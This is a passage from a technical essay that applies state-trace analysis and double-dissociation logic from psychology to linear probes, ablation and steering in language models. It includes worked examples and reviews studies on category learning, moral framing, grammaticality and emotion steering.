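|---|---|---|
| Single-monotonic | One curve that only rises or only falls | Yes |
| Single-nonmonotonic | One curve that turns back | Yes, if a score can rise and then fall as the parameter grows |
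| Double | Points on two separate curves | No |
| Scatter | Points that fill a region | No |

Two or more parameters can produce any of the four, because the conditions may happen to give points that lie on a curve. The two "no" answers assume that a small change in θ changes the scores only slightly, and that no two values of θ give the same pair of scores. Without these assumptions, a single parameter could trace a path that loops over the whole plot, although Ashby and Bamber know of no psychological model that comes close to this.

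### Five conditions by hand

Suppose a researcher measures accuracy on two tasks in five conditions.

| Condition | Task I | Task II |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| D | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| E | 0.75 | 0.65 |

Conditions A to D have the same order on both tasks, so one parameter can explain them, with θ equal to 1 in A, 2 in B, 3 in C and 4 in D. The gains can differ between tasks because each output function can have any shape as long as it rises with θ. From A to B, for example, task I improves by 0.10 and task II by only 0.03.

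Condition E does not fit. Accuracy on task I is higher in E than in C, which requires a higher θ in E, but accuracy on task II is higher in C, which requires the opposite. This is the only crossed pair among the ten pairs of conditions, but if the scores are exact, one crossed pair is enough to rule out a single parameter that helps both tasks.

However, one parameter can still produce all five points if performance on task I may fall as θ grows. With the conditions in the order A, B, E, C, D, task II scores rise throughout, while the task I score dips from 0.75 to 0.70 between E and C. Ordering the points by task II score works in the same way for any finite set of points whose task II scores all differ. Without some restriction on the curves, a few conditions can never show that two parameters vary. Dunn, Kalish and Newell (2014), in *State-trace analysis can be an appropriate tool*, give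 this as the reason for assuming that both output functions are monotonic.

### Reversed association

Dunn and Kirsner introduced the reversed association in 1988 and defined it as any nonmonotonic relation between two tasks. To find one, a researcher needs a pair of conditions in which both scores change in the same direction and another pair in which they change in opposite directions. In the worked example, both scores are higher in D than in C, but they change in opposite directions between C and E. Henson (2011) shows in *How to discover modules in mind and brain* that three conditions can be enough, using three levels of one experimental factor and two measures.

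A crossed pair on its own is weaker evidence, because a single process might help one task and harm the other. Every pair of conditions would then be crossed, and the trace would fall from left to right. If the output functions are monotonic, a single process must make either all the pairs agree or all of them cross. Finding one pair of each kind then rules out a single process, regardless of whether it would raise or lower each score.

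The ally-fitted and mixed-fitted probes in Jayabahu's game show an almost perfect DD2 but no reversed association, because each probe's two AUROCs sum to one and any number of probes would therefore lie on the same downward-sloping line.

Dunn and Kirsner also wanted to avoid assuming selective influence, and a reversed association does not require any condition to leave a task unaffected.

They also claimed that a reversed association appears only when the underlying processes are functionally independent, meaning that neither determines the other. Kadlec and van Rooij show that this holds if all the relations are monotonic and the tasks are process-pure, meaning that each task depends on one process and the two tasks depend on different ones. If the tasks share a process, a reversed association may not imply that the processes are independent.

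A simple version of their counterexample has a first process with efficiency p, between 0 and 1, and a second with efficiency −p². The first completely determines the second. Task I depends on the sum of the two, and task II depends on the first alone:

score I = p − p²

score II = p

| p | Task I | Task II |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

Both scores rise from the first row to the second. From the second to the third, the task I score falls while the task II score rises. This is a reversed association, even though the two processes never vary separately. The same objection applies to probes, because a linear probe adds up every feature that overlaps with its direction and so may not be process-pure.

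### What a monotonic trace rules out

Ashby and Bamber proved a result for monotonic traces, where neither score falls as θ grows. One parameter can reproduce a set of results if and only if no two conditions show the double dissociation DD2.

The argument that a single resource cannot produce DD2 already proves half of this. For the other half, one has to find a suitable parameter for any results that contain no DD2. Ashby and Bamber use the sum of the two scores in each condition i:

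θᵢ = score I in condition i + score II in condition i

If two conditions i and j have θᵢ < θⱼ, neither score can be higher in i. If score I were higher in i, score II would have to be lower there for the sum to be smaller. That would be DD2, which the results do not contain. The same reasoning applies to score II. If the sums are equal, both scores must be equal too, since any difference on one task would need an opposite difference on the other, which would again be DD2. Neither score falls as θ grows, so this single parameter reproduces the results.

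In the worked example, the sums for A, B, C and D are 1.05, 1.18, 1.45 and 1.70, and both scores rise with the sum. The construction fails for C and E, the pair that shows DD2, because E has a lower sum than C (1.40) but a higher score on task I.

The theorem does not extend to within-case double dissociations (DD1), because DD1 can occur when only one resource varies. The mildly and severely injured patients showed DD1 by losing different amounts of one resource, and their scores lie on a single rising curve.

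A monotonic trace does not rule out a single dissociation either. In the earlier example of a resource artefact, moderate damage impairs only the hard task, yet the easy and hard tasks have a monotonic trace.

### Parameters and systems

The number of varying parameters does not determine the number of systems or processes. Ashby and Bamber illustrate this with a cannon. An experimenter changes the angle of the barrel, the weight of the gunpowder and the weight of the ball, and records how high the ball rises, how long it stays in the air and how far it travels. Let v_x and v_y be the horizontal and vertical parts of the ball's initial velocity, and let g be the acceleration due to gravity. Ignoring air resistance,

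height = v_y² / (2g)

time = 2v_y / g

distance = 2v_x v_y / g

The experimenter changes three things, but they affect the results only through v_x and v_y. In a three-dimensional plot of the results, the points lie on a surface, so two parameters vary.

People who accept the same equations and the same plot could still reasonably disagree about how many processes the flight involves. One person might count a single process, because Newton's laws explain the whole flight. Another might count two, one that sets the ball's speed and one that sets its direction. A third might also count two, but divide the flight into vertical motion, which gravity affects, and horizontal motion, which it does not.

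The cannon also shows why the choice of measures matters. Height and time both depend on v_y alone, and combining their equations gives height = g × time² / 8. A plot of height against time is therefore a single rising curve, however the experimenter changes the angle and the powder. The experimenter would have to measure distance as well to discover the second parameter.

Ashby and Bamber call a model single-system if a small change to any one parameter affects both tasks or neither, and multiple-systems if some such change can affect only one task. This matches how memory researchers use the word "system", since damage to the hippocampus impairs memory for events but not the learning of procedures. Using these definitions, they prove (Proposition 3) that if a model of either kind can produce a trace with no horizontal or vertical stretch, some model of the other kind can produce it too.

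The proof that one system can imitate several is short. For each point (x, y) on the trace, define

θ₁ = x + y and θ₂ = x − y

The scores are then x = (θ₁ + θ₂)/2 and y = (θ₁ − θ₂)/2. Changing either parameter alone changes both scores, so this counts as a single-system model, yet it reproduces every point. This model is contrived, but Ashby and Bamber also show that two established theories of how people learn categories, one with a single system and one with two, can each produce all four types of plot.

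A perfectly horizontal or vertical line would rule out a single system, because the conditions would change one score but not the other. Researchers would need a lot of data to distinguish such a line from one with a very slight slope.

### The dispute over category learning

Two theories, COVIS and the generalized context model, were already at the centre of a dispute about what state traces show. In the experiments, people learn to sort images, such as patches of stripes, into categories. In a rule-based task, a simple rule works, such as putting patches with wide stripes in category A. In an information-integration task, people must combine the width and tilt of the stripes in a way that is hard to put into words. COVIS, which Ashby helped to develop, proposes a verbal system for the first task and a procedural system for the second. The generalized context model proposes one system for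 both, which compares each new image with remembered examples.

Stephens, Matzke and Hayes (2019), in *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology*, reanalyzed 63 datasets from 28 papers that Ashby and a colleague had cited as evidence for two systems. Only 10 departed significantly from a monotonic trace. About three would do so by chance at the usual 5% threshold, though this figure is rough because some of the datasets share data. Thirteen of the datasets were said to show different, often opposite, effects on the rule-based and information-integration tasks, and only one of these departed significantly. In that experiment, people who had to reach a target to earn a bonus for themselves and a partner did better on the information-integration task and worse on the rule-based one. Stephens and colleagues concluded that many of the published dissociations "disappear" under state-trace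 analysis.

Ashby and Bamber object that nearly all of them were single dissociations, as COVIS had predicted, and a monotonic trace can contain any number of those. They also criticize a suggestion that one parameter of the context model, the share of attention a person gives to one feature, could explain the results. As this share rises from 0 to 1, performance on the rule-based task keeps improving, but performance on the information-integration task peaks at 0.5, where both features receive equal attention, so the trace turns back. The suggestion could fit the monotonic traces only if every group of participants happened to fall on the same side of the peak. Anyone who assumed monotonicity could also mistake this one parameter for two.

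Dunn, Kalish and Newell had defended the assumption in 2014, in reply to a critique by Ashby. They argued that a measure of memory should not fall when memory improves, and that if scores could move either way, researchers could learn nothing about the mind from any experimental effect. If a score peaked in the middle of a parameter's range, they would look for a better measure. They agreed with Ashby that the method cannot count systems, but added that no statistical procedure could, because researchers have no agreed definition of a system.

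Ashby disagrees with Dunn and colleagues about what an accumulation of single dissociations shows. Ashby argued that if a multiple-systems theory correctly predicts ten new dissociations, and no known single-system theory explains them all, the ten together strongly support the multiple-systems theory. Dunn and colleagues reply that even 100 dissociations provide no support if each fits a one-dimensional trace. A single dissociation requires one score to stay the same. If that score actually changed slightly, the trace would be monotonic or the pair would be crossed, depending on the direction of the change.

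Ashby and Bamber are right that a single dissociation remains in the data even when the state trace is monotonic. But because resource artefacts can produce a single dissociation, it does not require a second parameter, let alone a second system. COVIS may still gain support from its correct predictions, by inference to the best explanation, if those results are less likely under its one-parameter rivals.

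The reanalysis also does not show that only one parameter varied, because a test may fail to detect a real departure from monotonicity. Stephens and colleagues acknowledge this, and their results for a second set of 16 datasets, on reasoning, depended heavily on the estimate of noise. Most of the original papers did not report how much participants varied, so Stephens and colleagues assumed a standard deviation for these papers. Six datasets departed significantly from a monotonic trace when they assumed 0.1, but none did when they assumed 0.2 or 0.3.

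### One parameter that looks like two

Several parameters can also produce a monotonic trace if they are functionally dependent. Dunn and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. Both measures may respond to the same combination of parameters, as height and time did for the cannonball, or the conditions may change the parameters in lockstep. For example, suppose people try to detect a faint light, and each person's answers depend on how sensitive they are and how readily they say "yes". If everyone says "yes" as readily as is best for their sensitivity, the rates of correct detections and false alarms will follow a single curve, although both parameters differ between people.

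Dunn and colleagues consider such coincidences unlikely in many experiments and recommend testing other conditions to rule them out. Both are plausible with probes, because two probes may have nearly the same direction, and two concepts that always occur together in a dataset will vary together.

In *State-Trace Analysis*, Yeates, Wills and colleagues (2014) tested the method on small artificial networks whose workings they knew. The networks learned to predict the next item in sequences made from two symbols. In one task, the first and third symbols of each group of three matched, and in the other they differed. The researchers measured how much better the networks predicted sequences that followed the rule than those that broke it, compared with networks trained on random sequences. They plotted the learning scores for the two tasks against each other at seven stages of training, for networks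 with learning rates of 0.15 and 0.4.

The learning rate controls how much the network's connections change after each error. Yeates and colleagues expected changing it to speed up or slow down learning along the same curve. But they found two curves in a simple recurrent network, which feeds a copy of its hidden layer back in as input at the next step. A straight line through all the points explained 94.6% of the variance, and allowing for the learning rate significantly raised this to 98.1%. When they removed the feedback and left only one layer of connections to train, a single line explained 99.4% of the variance, and allowing for the learning rate did not significantly improve the fit.

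This regression tests whether the points share a straight line, which is stricter than sharing a monotonic curve. But the two curves for the recurrent network are also clearly separate on the plot. Yeates and colleagues conclude that one system can contain several processes and that changing one setting can alter their balance. The experiment also varied both the learning rate and the amount of training. In the simpler network, both seem to have affected the scores only through how far learning had progressed. In the recurrent network, their effects did not combine in this way, so the second curve does not require a second system.

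### Plotting two probes against each other

Apparently no one has published a state-trace analysis of language models or probes. The closest work is a factor analysis of 156 language models' scores on 10 benchmarks, in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026). A single factor accounts for 75% of the variance. Factor analysis assumes that scores depend linearly on the factors, and it finds how many factors explain most of the variation. A state-trace analysis of two of the benchmarks would instead test whether any model scores higher than another on the first and lower on the second, by more than noise would explain.

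To apply the method to probes, a researcher could train one probe for concept A and another for concept B at the same layer and token position, then freeze both. The conditions could be several wordings of a prompt, each tested with several levels of noise added to an earlier layer. In every condition, the researcher would run the same held-out examples, calculate each probe's AUROC for its own concept and plot one AUROC against the other. Refitting the probes for each condition would change the output functions, so the points might not fall on a single curve even if only one thing varied in the network.

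Ashby and Bamber require the two scores in each condition to come from the same participants or groups. Psychologists have to plan for this, but two probes can read the same activation. Henson makes a similar point about brain imaging, which records many measures of one brain at once and so can reveal patterns that a single behavioural score cannot.

The AUROC is not suitable for every condition. If a researcher steers the model by adding the same vector to every activation at the layer where the probes read, all of a probe's scores shift equally and their ranking does not change. The average score is then a better measure. It also has a known output function. If a condition moves the activations a distance t along a direction d, the average scores change by

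change in score A = t (w_A · d)

change in score B = t (w_B · d)

where w_A and w_B are the directions of the two probes. Movement along one direction therefore produces a straight line. With w_A = (2, −1) and w_B = (1, 1), a step along (1, 0) raises the scores by 2 and 1, while a step along (0, 1) lowers the first by 1 and raises the second by 1. If the conditions combine these steps in different amounts, the points will scatter. If the two probes were parallel, the points would stay on a line however many things changed.

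This makes it easy to get a plot whose points scatter off a single curve. Rewording a prompt can change its length, tone and topic, and the outputs of two probes that are not parallel will usually change differently in response. This scatter would not show that concepts A and B vary separately. A useful control is to train two probes for concept A on separate halves of the training data and plot their outputs against each other. If the plot of A against B departs from a single curve no more than this control plot does, it provides no evidence of a second concept.

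Noise can also push points off a curve. Stephens and colleagues used a test that finds the closest set of scores with no crossed pairs, measures how far the real scores are from it, and simulates how often noise alone would produce a misfit as large. In the worked example, the smallest correction moves C and E by 0.025 each, so that both score 0.725 on task I. Making them equal on task II would move each by 0.05. A correction of 0.025 would be unremarkable if the scores had standard errors of 0.03, but strong evidence against a single curve if the standard errors were 0.005. For probes, the simulation should resample whole examples and keep each example's two scores together, because an unusual example can affect both. Bayesian versions of the test can measure support for a single curve, which a non-significant result does not provide.

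The design needs enough conditions, and their scores must overlap on at least one axis. If one prompt produces only low scores on both probes and another produces only high scores on both, a single curve could always connect the two groups.

Averaging across different groups can also make a one-dimensional trace look two-dimensional. Dunn, Newell and Kalish found a two-dimensional trace in an earlier category-learning experiment, but it became one-dimensional when later researchers separated the people who had learned well from those who had not. Probe results could show the same artefact if each condition mixes different kinds of sentence, so plotting each kind separately is a useful check.

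| Trace | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One rising curve | One varying quantity is enough to explain both readouts | Whether the probes read the same thing, or the conditions changed two concepts together |
| One falling curve | One quantity is enough, with opposite effects on the two readouts | Whether one label is simply the reverse of the other |
| One curve that turns back | Either one quantity with a nonmonotonic effect, or more than one quantity | Which of these is true |
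| Two curves or a scatter | More than one quantity varies | What the quantities are, and whether the model uses them |
| A horizontal or vertical line | The conditions change only one readout | Whether the arithmetic of the edit guaranteed this |

A researcher who finds a single curve can check for functional dependence by reanalyzing the same data. *Multiple latent variables but functionally dependent output mappings*, a study of how Chinese participants recognise faces, recommends dividing the data by a different experimental factor in the second analysis. One hidden variable should produce a single curve both times, so a nonmonotonic result in the second analysis would reveal more than one. If the points scatter instead, adding a third probe can help, because three measures can distinguish two varying quantities from three or more.

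The intact network and the two ablations by Palit and colleagues give three points for such a plot. Besides the crossed pair, they include a horizontal step, because one ablation lowered the toxicity probe's score without changing any next token. This step does not necessarily rule out a single system. The next token changes only when another token becomes more probable, so the ablation may have changed the model's probabilities without changing this measure.

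## Dissociations found by decoding alone

Some interpretability papers claim that a network represents two concepts separately because each of two probes tracks its own label but not the other's. Shi's October 2026 study of moral questions makes this claim and calls the pattern a double dissociation. Other papers use the term only for interventions. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) requires that ablating one subspace of the activations selectively impair one task, and that ablating another impair the other.

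### Two probes for moral questions

Shi took scenarios from three collections of moral judgments and turned them into two kinds of question. A rule-framed question cites a norm, such as being careful around unfamiliar animals, and asks whether an action is acceptable given that norm. A consequence-framed question asks whether an action is acceptable "considering the outcomes and effects on those involved". The training set had 180 questions for each of the four combinations of framing and correct judgment ("acceptable" or "unacceptable").

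The framing probe and the judgment probe both read the activation at the end of the prompt. The table gives the correlations between the probes' scores and the labels on the training questions.

| Model and layer | Framing probe with framing | Framing probe with judgment | Judgment probe with judgment | Between the two probes' scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, 10 of 28 | 0.899 | 0.025 | 0.856 | 0.030 |
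| Llama-3.1-8B, 11 of 32 | 0.875 | 0.002 | 0.888 | −0.032 |
| Mistral-7B, 15 of 32 | 0.978 | 0.007 | 0.909 | −0.021 |

In Qwen, the judgment probe's scores had a correlation of 0.022 with framing. Both probes classified all 240 held-out questions correctly, so overfitting alone does not explain the result.

This pattern meets both definitions of a double dissociation if the probes count as the patients and the labels as the tasks. Each probe does better on its own label than on the other label (DD1), and each does better on its own label than the other probe does (DD2). But the probes are instruments that Shi trained to differ.

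The low correlations are also partly due to arithmetic. When two labels are uncorrelated, a probe score's squared correlations with them cannot add up to more than 1. A probe whose score correlates at 0.978 with framing therefore cannot correlate at more than 0.21 with judgment, regardless of what the network computes. The limit is 0.44 for a probe that correlates at 0.899 with framing.

A fairer test is a state trace, which plots the two probes' average scores against each other for each of the four kinds of question. The points should lie near the corners of a rectangle, because changing the framing moves one score and changing the judgment moves the other. For some pairs of corners, both scores rise together, and for one pair, one score rises as the other falls. This is a reversed association, so more than one quantity varies. However, Shi wrote the questions to vary in two ways, and probes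 given only a plain list of each question's words could show the same pattern if the wording revealed both labels.

Classifiers given only the words of the questions also identified the framing of every held-out question, so wording alone was enough to predict this label. Shi then wrote 32 questions with new phrasings. On these, the word-based classifiers fell to 0.500 and 0.438, the activation probe reached 0.594, and a hand-written list of keywords reached 0.750. The probe got 19 of the 32 questions right, and guessing would do at least as well about one time in five, so there is little evidence that the probe detects more than wording. Shi therefore claims only that the models are sensitive to framing, not that they have internalised two styles of moral reasoning.

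Shi also acknowledges that framing and judgment are balanced overall but not within each source of scenarios, so the source partly predicts the framing. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe an extreme case of this overlap between source and label in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*. They took 250 questions from each of three benchmarks, one each for deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (inferring the best explanation). A probe in Qwen3-14B distinguished the three types with 100% accuracy. After the researchers subtracted the part of the activations that they could predict from the benchmark, the number of answer options and the response length, accuracy fell to about 33.5%, which is chance.

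In Sahoo and colleagues' data, benchmark and reasoning type always coincide (perfect aliasing). Subtracting everything that the benchmark predicts therefore also subtracts everything that distinguishes the reasoning types on average. Accuracy would have collapsed even if the probe had decoded reasoning type, so the collapse does not establish their conclusion that it had decoded the format of the questions.

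### How a probe can ignore an overlapping concept

Suppose that a study had no such confounds. A simple model shows how much two clean readouts would then reveal about the network. Let s be 1 for a rule-framed question and −1 for a consequence-framed one, and let p be 1 or −1 for the judgment. Suppose that each activation is

h = s·u + p·v + noise

where u and v are directions of length 1 with cosine c. If c is not zero, the two concepts overlap, and a change of framing also moves the activation partly along v. A probe with direction w gives the score

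w · h = s (w · u) + p (w · v) + w · noise

Judgment does not affect the probe's output as long as w · v = 0. The direction w = u − c·v meets this condition, because w · v = c − c = 0. Its response to framing is w · u = 1 − c², which is above zero unless u and v are parallel.

For example, let u = (1, 0) and v = (0.6, 0.8), so that c = 0.6. The framing probe is then u − 0.6v = (0.64, −0.48), and the judgment probe is v − 0.6u = (0, 0.8). Without noise, their scores are:

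| Framing s | Judgment p | Activation | Framing score | Judgment score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (1.6, 0.8) | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 1 | −1 | (0.4, −0.8) | 0.64 | −0.64 |
| −1 | 1 | (−0.4, 0.8) | −0.64 | 0.64 |
| −1 | −1 | (−1.6, −0.8) | −0.64 | −0.64 |

Each score follows its own label perfectly and ignores the other, although the concepts overlap considerably.

Ordinary training finds nearly this solution. With balanced labels and noise of variance σ² in every direction, a least-squares fit gives a direction proportional to

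w = u − [c / (1 + σ²)] v

With c = 0.6 and σ² = 0.1, the response to framing is 0.67 and the response to judgment is 0.05. The scores would correlate at 0.93 with framing and 0.08 with judgment, which is close to what Shi found. With stronger noise, the probe cancels less of the overlap, because doing so removes more of its own signal.

The example also shows that two directions can have uncorrelated scores without being orthogonal. The scores in the table have a correlation of zero, but the cosine between the two probes is −0.6, an angle of about 127 degrees. In general, the cosine between the noise-free probes is −c. Shi calls the framing and judgment directions orthogonal because their scores are almost uncorrelated, but near-zero correlation does not determine the angle between the probes or between the underlying directions u and v.

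Researchers who decode brain activity have the same problem, since a decoder's weights may serve partly to cancel out irrelevant correlations in the recordings. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* applies a standard correction by Haufe and colleagues, which multiplies the weights by the covariance matrix of the data, Σ:

a = Σw

In the example, this turns the framing probe (0.64, −0.48) into (0.64, 0), which points along u. Comparing the corrected directions would therefore show overlap that is not visible in the clean scores.

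### Pushing two readouts apart

Someone might reply that the readouts must be separate if an edit to the activations can raise one and lower the other. But such an edit exists for any two probes that are not parallel. Let a and b be the probes' directions, each of length 1, with cosine c. The edit δ has to satisfy

a · δ = 1 and b · δ = −1

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives (a − b) · δ = 2. A dot product cannot exceed the product of the two lengths, so δ must be at least 2 / ‖a − b‖ long. Since ‖a − b‖ = √(2 − 2c), the shortest possible edit has length

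2 / √(2 − 2c) = √(2 / (1 − c))

The edit δ = (a − b) / (1 − c) has exactly this length and satisfies both equations.

| Cosine between the probes | Length of the shortest edit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 |
| 0.9 | 4.47 |
| 0.99 | 14.14 |

Raising one score by 1 takes an edit of length 1 if the other score is free to change. Raising one score by 1 while lowering the other by 1 takes an edit only about 4.5 times as long, even at a cosine of 0.9.

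If an experimenter can change one concept's probe score without changing another's, the two probe directions are linearly independent, meaning that neither is a multiple of the other. A single component of the network could still write both concepts into the activations, and a single later component could read both. Even two probes for the same concept, trained on different halves of the data, will almost never be exactly parallel. An experimenter could therefore separate their scores in the same way, but this would not show that the network has two mechanisms for that concept.

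The length of the edit is somewhat informative. If the activations hardly vary along a − b when the network processes ordinary text, a long edit in that direction puts the network into a state it would never otherwise reach. A divergence between two readouts is therefore more informative when ordinary inputs produce it than when an edit does.

### Steering along the moral directions

Shi also intervened on Qwen by adding each probe's direction to the activation at layer 10, scaled to about 14% of a typical activation's length, and measured the change in the log-odds that the model would answer "acceptable". On rule-framed questions whose correct answer was "acceptable", the framing direction raised the log-odds by 2.03 and the judgment direction raised them by 1.11. So the framing direction, which barely correlated with judgment, influenced the model's judgments more than the direction trained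 to predict them.

This does not contradict the decoding result, because a model's judgment may well depend on the question's framing. The overlap between directions may also contribute. Shi steered with the probes' own weights, and adding a selective probe's weights to an activation can still change the score for another concept. In the two-number example, adding the framing probe's weights (0.64, −0.48) changes the judgment score by −0.38.

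The size and sign of the effect are uncertain. A separate set of results, apparently for the same layer, strength and kind of question, gives a change of −1.08 instead of +2.03. At a lower strength, the framing direction moved the log-odds by 1.72 on average, compared with 0.78 and 0.64 for two random directions, so the choice of direction matters.

Shi also tested scenarios in which the two framings call for opposite answers. Steering along the framing direction raised correct answers from 4 to 7 out of 10 on the rule-framed versions and left them at 8 out of 10 on the consequence-framed ones. Shi takes this as evidence that the direction acts specifically on one framing, but notes that the model's answers to the consequence-framed questions may have been too confident for steering to change.

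In another test, Shi added both directions, one at layer 5 and the other at layer 10, and then swapped their layers. The order mattered less than it did for most random pairs, which Shi takes as a sign of independent pathways. However, it mattered as little or less for about 8 of the 100 random pairs, so the evidence is weak. Ablating either direction had almost no selective effect. Similarly, *What, Where, and How* (2026) reports that probes for programming concepts stayed above 97% accuracy even for concepts whose ablation had no measurable effect.

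### Features that add up but are not independent

A stricter test of separation is to change one concept and check whether the others change too. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built on this idea. Suppose a researcher copies the part of the activations that supposedly encodes a city's continent from a prompt about Tokyo into a prompt about Paris. The model should now place Paris in Asia but still answer that its people speak French. One score measures how often the intended attribute changes, and another measures how often the other attributes stay the same.

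Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, used a similar test to ask whether clean decoding predicts clean steering. They generated 382,459 training sentences from a grammar and labeled each for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They varied the correlation between positive sentiment and science in the training data from none to perfect, and tested on 1,007 sentences without built-in correlations. The models were Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

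Linear probes identified the concepts about equally well until the correlation between them in the training data reached 0.5, and then began to do worse. The small effect of moderate correlations fits the algebra above, since a probe can learn to cancel an overlapping concept as long as enough examples separate the two. Most sparse autoencoder features responded to one concept, although each concept was usually spread over several features.

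For each value of each concept, such as past tense, the researchers then chose the feature that correlated with it most and set it to five times its highest normal activation. They measured the effects with new probes at the last layer. Two ratios summarise the results:

selectivity = effect of a feature on its own concept / sum of its effects on other concepts

independence = effect on a concept of its own feature / sum of the effects on it of other concepts' features

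Mueller and colleagues report these scores for three kinds of autoencoder, with correlations of 0.1 and 0.9 in the training data. Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 and average independence from 0.23 to 0.76, so the side effects typically added up to more than the intended effect. The best individual scores were 1.29 for selectivity and 1.67 for independence, so the researchers could steer at least some concepts fairly selectively. The scores sound worse than they are because each sum covers seven to nine values of other concepts. If there are eight, a selectivity of 0.5 means that the average side effect is a quarter as large as the intended one, which is still far from no effect. Correlated training data does not seem to cause the side effects, because raising the correlation from 0.1 to 0.9 increased average selectivity in four of the six comparisons.

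The researchers also steered two features at once, one for science and one for positive sentiment, and compared the result with the sum of their separate effects. If Δ is the change in the log-odds of a concept, they call the features disjoint when

Δ(both features) = Δ(first feature) + Δ(second feature)

The sums predicted the actual changes almost perfectly, with R² between 0.98 and 1.00. Effects can add up this way even when the features are not independent. Suppose the science feature raises the log-odds of science by 3 and the sentiment feature raises them by 1. If steering both raises them by 4, the features do not interact, but the sentiment feature still affects the log-odds of science.

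For one kind of autoencoder, the effects should add up as a matter of arithmetic, because the autoencoder operates on the last layer, which the linear probes also use. For the others, which operate on a middle layer, the effects might not have added up, so the fact that they did is evidence about the network. But all the measured effects are changes in probe scores, not in the text the models write. Mueller and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot establish that two mechanisms are independent by showing that their subspaces do not interact.

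### Grammaticality and string probability

Decoding evidence is more persuasive when the experimenter breaks the most obvious link between the target concept and its rival. For example, critics suspect that language models' apparent knowledge of grammar is only knowledge of what is likely, since the models learn to predict text. Grammaticality and probability are closely linked because people mostly write grammatical sentences, but an ungrammatical sentence can be more probable than a grammatical one. "The key to the cabinets are on the table" contains a common error, and people probably say it more often than many correct sentences with strange meanings.

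In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) damaged copies of 50,000 sentences from news and books by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They trained linear probes on the activations of six models to tell the originals from the damaged copies. The probes did better than string probability (the probability a model assigns to the whole sentence, here adjusted for length) on tests of grammar written by linguists, but worse on pairs of grammatical sentences that differed only in plausibility.

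This is DD2, with two readouts as the cases and two kinds of test as the tasks. It shows that the probe's score is not just a noisier version of string probability, because a noisier version would have done worse on both kinds of test. The two scores also correlated only weakly or moderately (0.09 to 0.47). But the same activations contain much of the information about string probability, since another linear readout predicted it from them with an R² of 0.51 to 0.73. The evidence supports two different readouts of one set of activations, and the readouts may overlap, as u and v did in the example.

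Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, manipulated the link directly. Their July 2026 study covers 25 models with between 14 million and 14 billion parameters. It uses a mass-mean probe, whose direction is the average activation of grammatical sentences minus that of ungrammatical ones. Unlike a least-squares probe, this one does not cancel an overlapping concept. If s now stands for grammaticality and p for high or low probability, and the two have a correlation of ρ in the training data, the direction is proportional to

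u + ρv

A correlation with probability therefore tilts the probe towards v, and reversing the correlation tilts it the other way.

Li and Kim reversed the usual correlation between grammaticality and probability by taking their ungrammatical training sentences from the most probable 20% and their grammatical ones from the least probable 20%. A probe that relied only on probability would learn from these that improbable sentences are grammatical. It should then perform at or below chance on ordinary test sentences, where grammatical sentences tend to be more probable. Instead, the change in a model's average accuracy ranged from a loss of 3.19 percentage points to a gain of 6.12. When they strengthened the usual correlation, the changes ranged from −2.61 to +1.53 points.

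A loss of 3 points is noticeable because these probes are not very accurate. In a related experiment, five of the strongest models averaged 66.6% on English sentences, where guessing gives 50%. But the loss is much smaller than one would expect if probability explained the whole result. It is also reassuring that probes detected errors at the word where a sentence became ungrammatical, but not at the token just before it.

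Even with probability ruled out, the grammar probes might be detecting some other property. Li and Kim also tested whether the probes could sort sentences by properties such as plausibility, factual truth and how easily a reader can picture them. About 11% of these tests succeeded, compared with 56% when probes for one kind of grammatical error were tried on others. The probes therefore partly detect a more general kind of acceptability. Li and Kim removed it by subtracting the grammar direction's component along the average direction for the other properties, much as u − c·v removes judgment. Performance on grammar hardly changed, while subtracting the average direction of other grammar probes ruined it. The study did not intervene on the models, so it does not show whether this direction affects which words they produce.

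### What two clean readouts establish

Two selective probes do rule out one interesting possibility, that the activations place both concepts on a single axis. A model might treat rule-framed questions and prohibited actions alike, as simply more "strict". In that case,

h = (αs + βp) u + noise

where α and β are fixed numbers. Every linear probe would then respond to framing and judgment in the same ratio, α to β. One probe could not follow framing while another followed judgment. Shi's result excludes this for the questions tested, even if both probes rely on wording.

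Linear independence is also enough for some practical purposes. To monitor a model for one concept, a user needs a score that does not vary with another concept, and a selective probe provides one whether or not the network has separate mechanisms for the two. The user has to check the probe on new kinds of text, since Shi's framing probe did poorly on new phrasings. But a failure of selective steering, like the one Mueller and colleagues found, would not by itself make the monitor less accurate.

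Probing also leaves the network undisturbed, so its results describe states the network reaches on ordinary inputs. That makes it an easy way to test claims about what a network's activations contain. The linguist Roni Katzir, whom Wang and colleagues quote, wrote that the distinction between grammaticality and likelihood is "entirely foreign" to language models. Li and Kim's result with reversed training sets counts against that claim, because a direction learned from unlikely grammatical sentences and likely ungrammatical ones still sorted new sentences by grammaticality.

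## Dissociations produced by intervention

Even if two probes each decode a concept cleanly, the network may not use the information they read. Ablation and steering can test whether it does, because they change the activations that later layers receive, and researchers can then measure the effect on the model's answers. This is closer than decoding to testing a patient after an injury, because decoding alone does not damage the network.

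The layer where probes best decode a concept may not be the best place to steer it. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, studied emotion in three models that accept text, audio and images. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, probes trained on emotions in audio or images transferred to text best at the last of 28 layers. But steering that layer towards joy raised a separate classifier's probability that the model's text expressed joy by only 0.02, no more than steering in a random direction did. Steering four earlier layers together raised it by 0.55.

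The paper calls this a 26-fold gap, but part of it comes from comparing one layer with four. Steering layer 18 alone raised the probability by 0.15, and the confidence interval just included zero. An edit to the last layer also leaves no later layers to act on it. In another model, MiniCPM-o-4.5, the best layer for steering came after the best layer for reading. The safest conclusion is that probe accuracy is a poor guide to where an edit will change behaviour.

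### One network, many lesions

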